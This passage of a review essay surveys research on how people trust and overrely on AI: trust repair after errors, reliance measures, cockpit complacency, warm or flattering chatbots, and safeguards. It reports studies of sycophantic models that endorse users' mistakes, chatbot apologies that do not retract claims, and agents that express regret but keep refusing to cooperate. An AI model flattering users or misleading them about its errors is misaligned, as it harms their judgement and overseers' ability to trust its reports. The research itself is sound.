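Jones and colleagues also compared language models with human advisers, who were other participants. The models persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good record helped the models more. Perhaps people take a correct answer from a machine as a sign of general ability, and one from a stranger as luck. The models may also have argued better than the human advisers, who had no special expertise. These participants had no general aversion to advice from a machine, even though they received feedback on its mistakes.

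Outside the laboratory, many users seem to take errors calmly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false statements that language models present as fact, 49% of participants said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. One wrote, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less." Some of those who lost trust had not known about the problem until they saw an example in the survey. This fits the idea that disappointment depends on expectations, since people who already know that chatbots make things up have less reason to be surprised by another false statement.

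*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports that errors by human advisers lowered participants' trust in them and willingness to consult them again. The older view that people judge machines' errors harshly but forgive human ones therefore looks too simple for chatbots. It came from studies of tools that people expected to be nearly perfect, and many users no longer expect that.

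### Shared values and past performance

The psychologists Timothy Earle, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher developed a model that allows for both patterns described at the start, one for performance and one for motives. They created it to explain how people respond to hazards that others manage, such as radiation from mobile phone masts. In their terms, trust depends on whether people think the managers share their values, while confidence depends on the managers' past performance. Either can lead people to cooperate, for example by accepting a mast in their neighbourhood.

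*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003) applied an early version of the model to a random sample of 1,313 Swiss citizens and found that both trust and confidence, in this sense, affected people's willingness to accept electromagnetic fields nearby. The model fitted the answers very well after minor changes, but it needs testing on another set of answers because researchers adjusted it to fit these. The survey was also taken only once, so it cannot show what happens after an error.

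In the model, information about morality outweighs information about performance, and this affects how people respond to errors. If residents think a phone company shares their concern for safety, they may treat one high radiation reading as a mistake. If they think it hides bad readings, years of good ones will not reassure them, because those come from the company too. Good results can repair a reputation for incompetence but do much less to repair one for dishonesty, because a dishonest party would also want to produce them.

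How much people weigh values depends on the situation. Earle and Siegrist (2008) argue in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* that the link between trust and perceived risk depends mainly on how morally important an issue seems and how much people think they know about it. A programmer who tests every line of code from an AI tool can probably ignore the developer's values, but a patient who cannot judge a chatbot's medical advice has more reason to ask whose interests it serves.

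Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence by whether people have a choice, whereas Earle, Siegrist and Gutscher distinguish them by what people base their judgement on. If an operator chooses an automatic pump because of its good record, Luhmann would call this trust and Earle and colleagues would call it confidence. Confidence in their sense also requires some attention to evidence, while someone who is confident in Luhmann's sense hardly thinks about the matter. Their distinction is closer than Luhmann's to the one that Everett and colleagues make between moral and performance trust.

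If the model holds for AI, users should lose less trust in a chatbot that gives the wrong train time, and regain it sooner, than in one that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid for it. But a greater loss of trust in the second chatbot would not show that users regard it as a person, since they might be judging the motives of the company behind it.

### Apologies, denials and repairs

Researchers on trust between people distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes competence failures as inability or error and integrity failures as dishonesty or moral failure. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues compared apology and denial as responses to accusations of each kind. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either because she did not know the rules or to please a client.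 An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about integrity.

The usual explanation is that people weigh good and bad behaviour differently when judging competence than when judging integrity. If a pianist plays a difficult piece well once, people conclude that she can play it, even if she also plays it badly, but they conclude from a single theft that a cashier is willing to steal, however many days he has been honest. An apology admits guilt and promises improvement. People can believe the promise after a failure of competence, but after a failure of integrity the admission damages trust more than the promise can repair it.

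The first half of this pattern seems to hold for robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes research in which an apology helped repair trust after people blamed a robot's error on incompetence. The evidence for the second half is weaker. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility worked better than denials, and a denial was sometimes worse than no response. This may be because people in robot experiments often watch the failure happen. The accountant denied something participants had only heard about, whereas a robot that denies dropping a box in front of them is plainly wrong. A fairer comparison would have a robot deny an accusation that participants could not check.

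An AI system can repair trust after an error by blaming an outside cause, as long as it doesn't deny the failure. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and gave different explanations. Trust recovered most when the robot cited an external cause and least when it cited its own integrity. People have less reason to expect another error if something outside the robot caused the first one.

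*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring a robot's perceived ability and integrity as failures accumulate. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes a study in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure. This resembles the way people react to a friend who breaks a promise. Someone who cared only about performance could also react this way, because the robot had both failed the task again and wrongly predicted that it would improve.

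Improving a system restores trust more effectively than any apology or other statement. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites a study in which visible improvements to a system raised trust above its original level. This result supports the performance view most strongly, because no apology was needed. But people who make amends also regain trust partly by behaving better, and few experiments have tested whether good results alone can restore trust after an AI system has deceived someone.

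When a chatbot apologizes, users cannot assume that anything has changed. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake over rote or empathic ones, although preferences varied with the mistake and the person. Every chatbot in the study apologized, so the study cannot show that apologies restored trust. An explanation is useful if it is true and helps the user predict the next mistake, but a made-up explanation gives the user a second false statement.

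*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how language models reply when users dispute a claim. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology. Of these, 58.7% still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology, so an apology was only weak evidence that the model had given up its claim. Maintaining a claim is right if the claim is true, and the apology may then be mere politeness. But users who take an apology as an admission of error will often be mistaken.

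Experiments in which AI agents play cooperation games with each other show a similar gap between words and conduct. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents apologised after rounds in which cooperation had broken down, and could also transfer compensation. Some then cooperated, while others expressed regret but kept refusing to. People take each other's apologies seriously partly because breaking one's word harms one's reputation and troubles one's conscience. Most chatbots face no such consequences within a conversation, so a user who wants to know whether the error will recur has to test the system again.

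## Overreliance from inattention, and how it is measured

People can learn from an AI system's errors only if they notice them, and they notice fewer once they stop checking. If people treat AI as a dependable background system, like money or aviation, many will stop checking it and so overrely on it, especially when it rarely fails. Hardly anyone inspects a banknote from a cash machine, for example, because forgeries are so rare.

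Inattention is consistent with the view that people trust AI as they trust each other, since people don't check up on good friends either. Baltes and colleagues note that philosophers often connect trust with not monitoring the trusted party. But people stop checking on a friend because they believe in the friend's goodwill. If people instead rely on AI as a background system, a steady record and something else to attend to should be enough to make them stop checking, even if the system is an instrument panel with no personality.

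### Scoring appropriate reliance

To tell whether people rely on an AI system too much, researchers need to know what they would have answered without it. In most experiments people therefore answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 20 used this procedure. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores for it in 2023:

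- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a person and an AI system separately answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 56, only the AI on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6, so the AI scores 80 and the person 70. After seeing the AI's answers, the person switches in 18 of the 24 cases where only the AI was right (75%) and keeps their own answer in 7 of the 14 where only they were right (50%). The person's final score is 56 + 18 + 7, or 81. That is only one more than the AI's score alone, while someone who always knew whose answer to pick would score 94.

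Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, can be used to estimate roughly whether the person would do better by trusting the AI more or less. In this model, people follow a piece of advice if how convincing it seems passes a threshold. Changing their general level of trust moves the threshold but doesn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

| The person | Rightly switches (of 24) | Rightly holds firm (of 14) | Total right |
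|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 14 | 70 |
| Trusts it less than in the example | 13 | 10 | 79 |
| As in the example | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| Trusts it more than in the example | 21 | 4 | 81 |
| Always follows the AI | 24 | 0 | 80 |
| Tells good advice from bad better | 21 | 10 | 87 |
| Tells them apart perfectly | 24 | 14 | 94 |

When people trust an AI more, they switch to its advice more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. The total number of errors hardly changes between the two middle levels of trust. Only a better ability to tell good advice from bad reduces both kinds of error, switching to wrong advice and failing to switch to right advice.

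Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the two problems separately. They first count how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it. In the example this is 25 times out of 38 (18 rightly and 7 wrongly), provided that the person and the AI gave the same answer in the six cases both got wrong. They then calculate how many answers a perfectly discerning person would get right if they followed the AI equally often. That person would follow all 24 pieces of good advice and one piece of bad advice, and get 93 right. Of the 13 answers between the actual score of 81 and the best possible score of 94, one is lost to the wrong level of trust and 12 to following the AI in the wrong cases.

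They found much the same in data from a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little compared with their failure to tell when it was right. The benchmark is demanding because it assumes that someone could know the better choice in every case, but the conclusion also held with a more cautious version. If this holds generally, telling people to trust AI less addresses the smaller of the two problems.

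Inattention can cause either problem. Never checking the AI's advice puts a person's behavior in the row for always following the AI, and someone who checks carelessly cannot tell good advice from bad.

The choice of measure affects how bad a result looks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, recommends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The person in the example ends up with the AI's answer in 74 of the 80 cases where it was right (93%), but catches only 7 of its 20 errors (35%), counting as missed the six that the person and the AI both got wrong. In most of the 74 cases the person already agreed with the AI, so the 93% is a poor measure of judgement.

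The usual procedure may also hide what it is meant to measure. Participants who must answer before they see the AI's answer have already thought about the question, whereas most people who use a chatbot have not. These experiments therefore better show how people weigh advice against their own opinion than whether they would have formed an opinion without being asked.

### Complacency in the cockpit

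Research on pilots and machine operators tested inattention more directly. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

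After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. This is strong evidence that constant reliability leads people to monitor automation less when they have other tasks to do. The effect is hard to explain by trust in anyone's goodwill, because the automation was only a monitoring routine.

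However, the comparison was between constant and varying reliability, not between rare and frequent failures. Better evidence on rarity comes from a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The task involved no automation, so rarity alone can make people miss what they are looking for.

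Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied what they called automation bias, using automated cues instead of looking for information oneself. They distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it, from errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

In a simulator study published in 1998, airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that triggered no alarm. They also received a false engine fire warning that the other instruments contradicted. Every pilot whose data the researchers could analyse shut the engine down, and most later recalled at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

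A 1999 experiment with 80 students included a comparison group without automation. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and half also had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it 65% of the time. They would have done better on these occasions without the aid, so their errors count as overreliance even in the narrower sense.

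In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. The review also covers people who looked at the contrary evidence and still followed the automation, as if they had not taken it in, so getting people to open the right window on the screen is not always enough.

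Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Because nobody can watch everything, someone who divides attention sensibly will check a reliable instrument less often and sometimes miss a fault. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that people checked less than they should have.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals an error, and that an error which gets through wastes an hour. Checking then saves time only if more than one answer in 30 is wrong. For a tool that is wrong less often, not checking is the sensible policy, even though some errors get through. But if an error could kill a patient, even a very reliable tool needs checking. Moray's objection is fair when applied to most everyday talk of people being "lazy" with AI. It largely doesn't apply to the 1999 experiment, because the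 students had accurate gauges in front of them and the comparison group showed that reading them was feasible.

### Checking what language models write

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model can explain its answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

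*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) suggests that this is because a source or a contradiction gives readers something they can check, while an explanation may only sound convincing. This fits older research on explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations had often failed to produce appropriate reliance and had sometimes made reliance worse.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people responded to advice from an AI system that combined several kinds of input. People corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% of cases with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by two to four percentage points, but they did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

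In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.43. People tended to report more reliance if they used the AI's explanations and less if they used the underlying evidence. Perhaps reading an explanation feels like checking the answer. But people who already doubted the AI may have been more inclined to look at the evidence, and the correlations were modest.

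None of this proves that inattention was the cause. Someone may accept a wrong answer after careful thought because the question is too hard. This probably happened often in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which people discussed difficult questions with a language model. Inattention is a better explanation when people could have found the error but did not look.

Lumbroso points out that several coding agents still ask users to approve commands they cannot realistically assess in the time available. An approval is then evidence only that the user clicked a button. If a rule requires only approval, an overseer can satisfy it without understanding anything about the agent's work, so a company that counts approvals as human oversight may have very little oversight.

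### Why the remaining errors are hard to catch

The best language models now answer most easy questions correctly, which can make users complacent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, 136 in all, and those within a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

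The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. If errors occur independently, a user who asks 20 questions of a model that is right 97% of the time has a better than even chance of seeing no errors. That user may reasonably, but not quite correctly, conclude that the model can answer questions of this kind.

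The usual ways of checking an answer without doing the work oneself are also less useful than they seem:

- **Asking again.** If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their errors tend to recur on the same questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and asking again would not expose those errors.
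- **Trying a similar question.** Among the 12 best models, most groups with any errors (61% to 85%, depending on the model) had them in only one of the four versions. The model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. A user who tested it on one of those three would learn nothing about the fourth.
- **Asking another model.** Different models often fail on the same question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

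Wrong answers also look much like right ones. An AI judge classified about 40% of the failures as off by one or wrong in a single element, though a second judge put the figure at 32%. Of the failed attempts, 95% were wrong answers and only 3% were refusals. Some models hedged more than others, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so a user cannot tell whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

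How difficult a question seems to a user is also a poor guide to whether the model will get it right. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. Across question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Someone who checks only the answers to the questions that seem hardest will therefore tend to miss the model's mistakes.

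Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the results don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. They also didn't test people who were checking a model's answers. But people given one question from each group answered 91% correctly, typically in about a minute. A person who looked at the picture would usually catch a model's miscount, so accepting it would be overreliance from inattention rather than inability.

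### Remedies

If inattention causes overreliance, one remedy is to make people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which gives companies that want satisfied customers little reason to adopt them.

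*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists cognitive forcing among the few measures that have improved reliance, but it doesn't always work. In an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who did so before seeing the AI's prediction did not clearly do better than those who saw it straight away. This may be because forming an opinion first helps only people who know something the AI doesn't.

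Answering first also gives up much of the time that AI saves, and it is impractical for long outputs such as computer programs. A programmer can instead decide beforehand which tests the program must pass, and a lawyer can list the points that a contract must cover. This keeps some of the benefit of answering first, because the person has thought about what a right answer would look like before seeing a plausible one.

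A second remedy is to show people the system's failures. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced some of the aid's rare failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study also partly answers Moray's objection, because the researchers recorded how much of the relevant information people looked at, as well as whether they missed a fault.

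Seeing failures can lower trust in everything the system does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists a poor first impression of the AI as one factor that made reliance less appropriate. Having the AI argue against an answer can cause a similar problem. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but led people to reject more good advice, while one that simply recommended answers did the reverse. Both changed how often people accepted advice, like moving up or down the middle rows of the table in the worked example, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

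Examples of failure are more useful if they show people which answers to check. About three-quarters of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined were errors of visual perception. A warning that a model often miscounts objects in pictures would direct a user's attention to those answers, whereas a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives no reason to check one answer over another. Even a specific warning covers only a type of question, because the models' failures on particular questions were so hard to predict. Lumbroso describes a convention that goes further by requiring an AI agent to state in each report what it did not verify, though someone still has to check that the statement is true.

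The third remedy is spot checks. If a system is wrong 3% of the time and someone checks a random tenth of its output, they will find about one error for every 330 outputs the system produces, even if they never miss one. This may be enough to estimate the system's reliability, but it will do little to keep the checker alert. The people who searched images for tools checked every image, and they still missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare.

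Airport security has a better version, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, then tells the screeners whether they caught them. Firms could do the same for people who review AI output. If a firm planted 50 errors in a reviewer's documents and the reviewer caught 35, the firm would know that the reviewer catches about 70% of errors of that kind. If the reviewer also found 14 real errors, the documents probably contained about 20, of which about six remain.

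Planted errors show reviewers more failures without making the system worse. They have to resemble the system's real errors, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes. Someone also has to remove the ones that reviewers miss. A hospital or a law firm can do this, but someone who uses a chatbot at home has nobody to plant errors for them. When a mistake would be serious, they will usually do better to open the sources the chatbot cites.

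## Overreliance from a warm or humanlike manner

People may also follow a wrong answer because they like whoever gave it. A patient who would question a brusque doctor may accept a kind doctor's mistake because asking for a second opinion would feel ungrateful. If people rely on AI much as they rely on each other, a chatbot's warmth, human voice and apparent concern should make them follow its advice more often, even when the advice is no more accurate.

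Studies of this prediction often merge three outcomes: liking a system, saying that one trusts it, and acting on its advice. Only the last is reliance, and any of the three can occur without the others. Someone may enjoy talking to a cheerful chatbot and tell a researcher that it is trustworthy, but still look up the dose of a drug elsewhere.

### Warm and neutral versions of the same advice

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to decide on a budget for an invented city that faced flooding. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, leaving less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and answered both questions again.

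Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. A warm version praised the user's questions and added emojis, while a neutral one did neither. For half of the participants in each group, the assistant also explained the arguments in terms of their own work, studies or hobbies. In the table, a positive estimate means a larger move away from the experts, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

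| Standardised path estimate | Loss of confidence in the experts | Rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | −0.15* | −0.04 |
| Personal context | −0.15* | −0.01 |
| Extra effect of combining the two | 0.20* | 0.08 |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | 0.20* | 0.21* |
| Emotional trust in the assistant | −0.20* | Not significant |

Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Neither warmth nor personal context detectably affected these decisions. The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal context made the drop about seven points smaller, but adding both left it about the same as with the plain assistant.

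Of the two kinds of trust, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted the decision. But participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have judged the assistant competent because they had just sided with it. The budget decision had no correct answer, so the experiment could measure reliance but not overreliance. Participants rated even the neutral assistant at about 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one.

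In another experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), the same researchers gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with right answers, such as which country has the most forest per person. A warm or neutral chatbot suggested an answer to each, three right and three wrong, and participants could check anything online. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers, which would raise a 40% chance to about 58%, but the margin of error runs from hardly any increase in the odds to a fourfold increase.

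The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore work like a general increase in trust. Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right or on whether they checked the answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited them for none.

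Both experiments kept the quality of the advice the same, but making a chatbot warmer may also make its advice worse. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more inclined to agree with users. Someone who relied on such a model only as much as on a plain one would still accept more wrong answers. Neither experiment tested the situation that worries Schneier, in which a friendly manner hides a company's reasons for recommending something.

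### Seeing a mind in the system

A chatbot's manner might affect reliance by making people think it has a mind. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who attribute a mind to ChatGPT take more of its advice. They asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 mental states, such as planning, memory, happiness and fear. In a separate task, participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their answers.

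When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not switch more often (correlation −0.10), and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice, while those who attributed more feeling to it took slightly less.

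People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did, however, report trusting it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Those who said they trusted its advice on the population questions also followed that advice more (a correlation of 0.58), so stated trust was still a useful guide to behaviour. But some of the trust people report in a chatbot seems to be a feeling about it that has little effect on whether they take its advice.

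The study measured beliefs that people already had, so it cannot show what would happen if a company made its chatbot seem more conscious. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it were. When the advice differed from a person's own answer, each was right about half the time, so switching to the advice did not change accuracy on average. The study therefore provides evidence about willingness to take advice but little about overreliance.

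Colombatto and colleagues also cite experiments in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had humanlike features such as a name, a gender and a voice. But they note earlier evidence that humanlike features affect people's reported trust more than their behavior.

Even stated trust does not always depend on how human a system seems. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students, about two-thirds of them in computer science. Their trust in ChatGPT depended most on how expert they thought it was and how they judged its ethical risks. Whether they found it humanlike did not predict their trust, although a sample this small could miss a modest effect. The students cared about more than competence, but a student can worry about ethical risks such as bias or privacy without thinking of ChatGPT as a person.

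### Advisers who share a user's values

People often take personal problems to friends who share their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they choose AI advisers in the same way. The study measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas.

Suppose someone who values caring for others above achievement has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One adviser recommends the party because being there shows care. A second recommends it because going would be good for the person's reputation. A third recommends staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants most often wanted to ask an adviser like the third, which matched their values but not the expected decision. They chose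 it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both and 29% for the one that matched only the decision.

This could mean that people want a sympathetic adviser who challenges them, as a good friend might. It could also mean that some participants chose the third adviser because it recommended what they already wanted to do, since Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking. When two advisers recommended the same expected decision, sharing the participant's values made no clear difference.

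The preference also faded when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, and none of the three was a clear favourite. Participants refused to consult any of them 12% of the time, but refused to let any of them act on their behalf 38% of the time. The study recorded only stated choices, but these suggest that people can like an adviser's reasoning without wanting to let it make a decision for them.

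### Flattery

Unlike a warm tone, flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, changes what a chatbot tells people as well as how it tells them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a language model. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's conduct as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

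People who talked to the approving version trusted it 8% more to be capable and reliable and 9% more to be moral, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. These differences probably overstate the effect of flattery, because the comparison group talked to a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly.

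Participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. This complicates the idea that flattery works by making a chatbot seem like a friend. People can discount a friend's support as loyalty, but agreement from a system they consider neutral looks like evidence that they are right. Flattery may therefore do the most harm to users who see AI as an impartial tool.

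A chatbot that agrees too readily can also cause overreliance, even if users don't like it more. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. On average, the students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, and they spent more time on unhelpful advice with the agreeable one. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, so user ratings alone would not have revealed the problem, and 17 of the 24 did not notice the flattery. The agreeable chatbot gave worse advice, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of its manner.

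### Longer use and personal advice

Short experiments on factual tasks could miss much of how a warm manner affects people who use chatbots as companions. In a quiz, people have a reason to care about accuracy and can often check the answer. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner has no answer to look up, and may care more about feeling understood. Attachment also takes time to develop, and participants who use a chatbot for ten minutes have no history with it. Most of these experiments also give every participant a chatbot's advice, so they cannot measure whether people turn to the chatbot instead of a friend.

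Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 American adults over three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of the same model about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The three versions had identical instructions on tone. A control group had no chatbot.

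The flattering version made people feel better understood than the neutral version did, and more inclined to act on its advice, but no more certain of their own views. Of these reactions, only feeling understood grew during the study. People who used the flattering version became nearly as willing to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. This gap in willingness was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The flattering group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but was slightly less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

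These effects are small, but they are the clearest evidence for the prediction. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference in whom people wanted to ask for advice, which is more like how people choose a confidant than how they choose a tool. The effects might be larger outside the study, because its chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, and many commercial chatbots remember their users.

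People may intend to act on advice without doing so. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice does not improve their well-being. This shows that reliance on personal advice from AI is common, but not that a warm manner causes it.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes another experiment, a four-week study in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use, including text and two styles of voice. The assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

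### Changing the style

The evidence that a plainer style reduces overreliance is weak, although such a style would be an obvious remedy if a warm manner caused much of the problem. In the flood-barrier experiment, the plain assistant was at least as persuasive as the others. In the quiz, a neutral style reduced agreement with wrong answers, but it may have reduced agreement with right ones almost as much.

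Cheng and colleagues tested the remedy more directly in a second experiment, in which 804 people read an AI's reply to an imagined conflict. The researchers varied whether the reply was flattering or critical, and whether its wording was friendly or machine-like. Flattery changed people's judgement of who was in the right, but friendly wording did not. Friendly wording mainly made the critical version seem more moral. Removing it could therefore fail to reduce the harm from flattery while making honest chatbots less appealing.

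Hedged wording has better support. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues (cited by Yazan and colleagues), people agreed less with an AI search engine's answers, and gave more correct answers themselves, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so the more humanlike wording worked better. Hedges help only if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, because a chatbot that hedged everything would make people doubt its good advice too.

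Companies could also let users choose a chatbot's style. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The versions were unlabeled, and some people might have chosen differently if they had known which one was designed to agree with them. But offering a choice of styles alone would probably leave many users with the flattering version.

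The more promising remedy is to train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, as the better chatbot did in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Users' ratings are a poor guide for this training, because people in both experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Instead of relying on ratings, a company could give test users a task with known errors, as Bo and colleagues did, and count how many errors they fix with the chatbot's help.

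## Whether AI has the safeguards that support confidence in money and aviation

People who cannot tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones depend on someone else to test it. Bank customers and airline passengers also depend on other people's checks, though most never think about it. They are usually right not to, because banks and airlines operate under safeguards that took decades and many disasters to develop.

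### What protects bank customers

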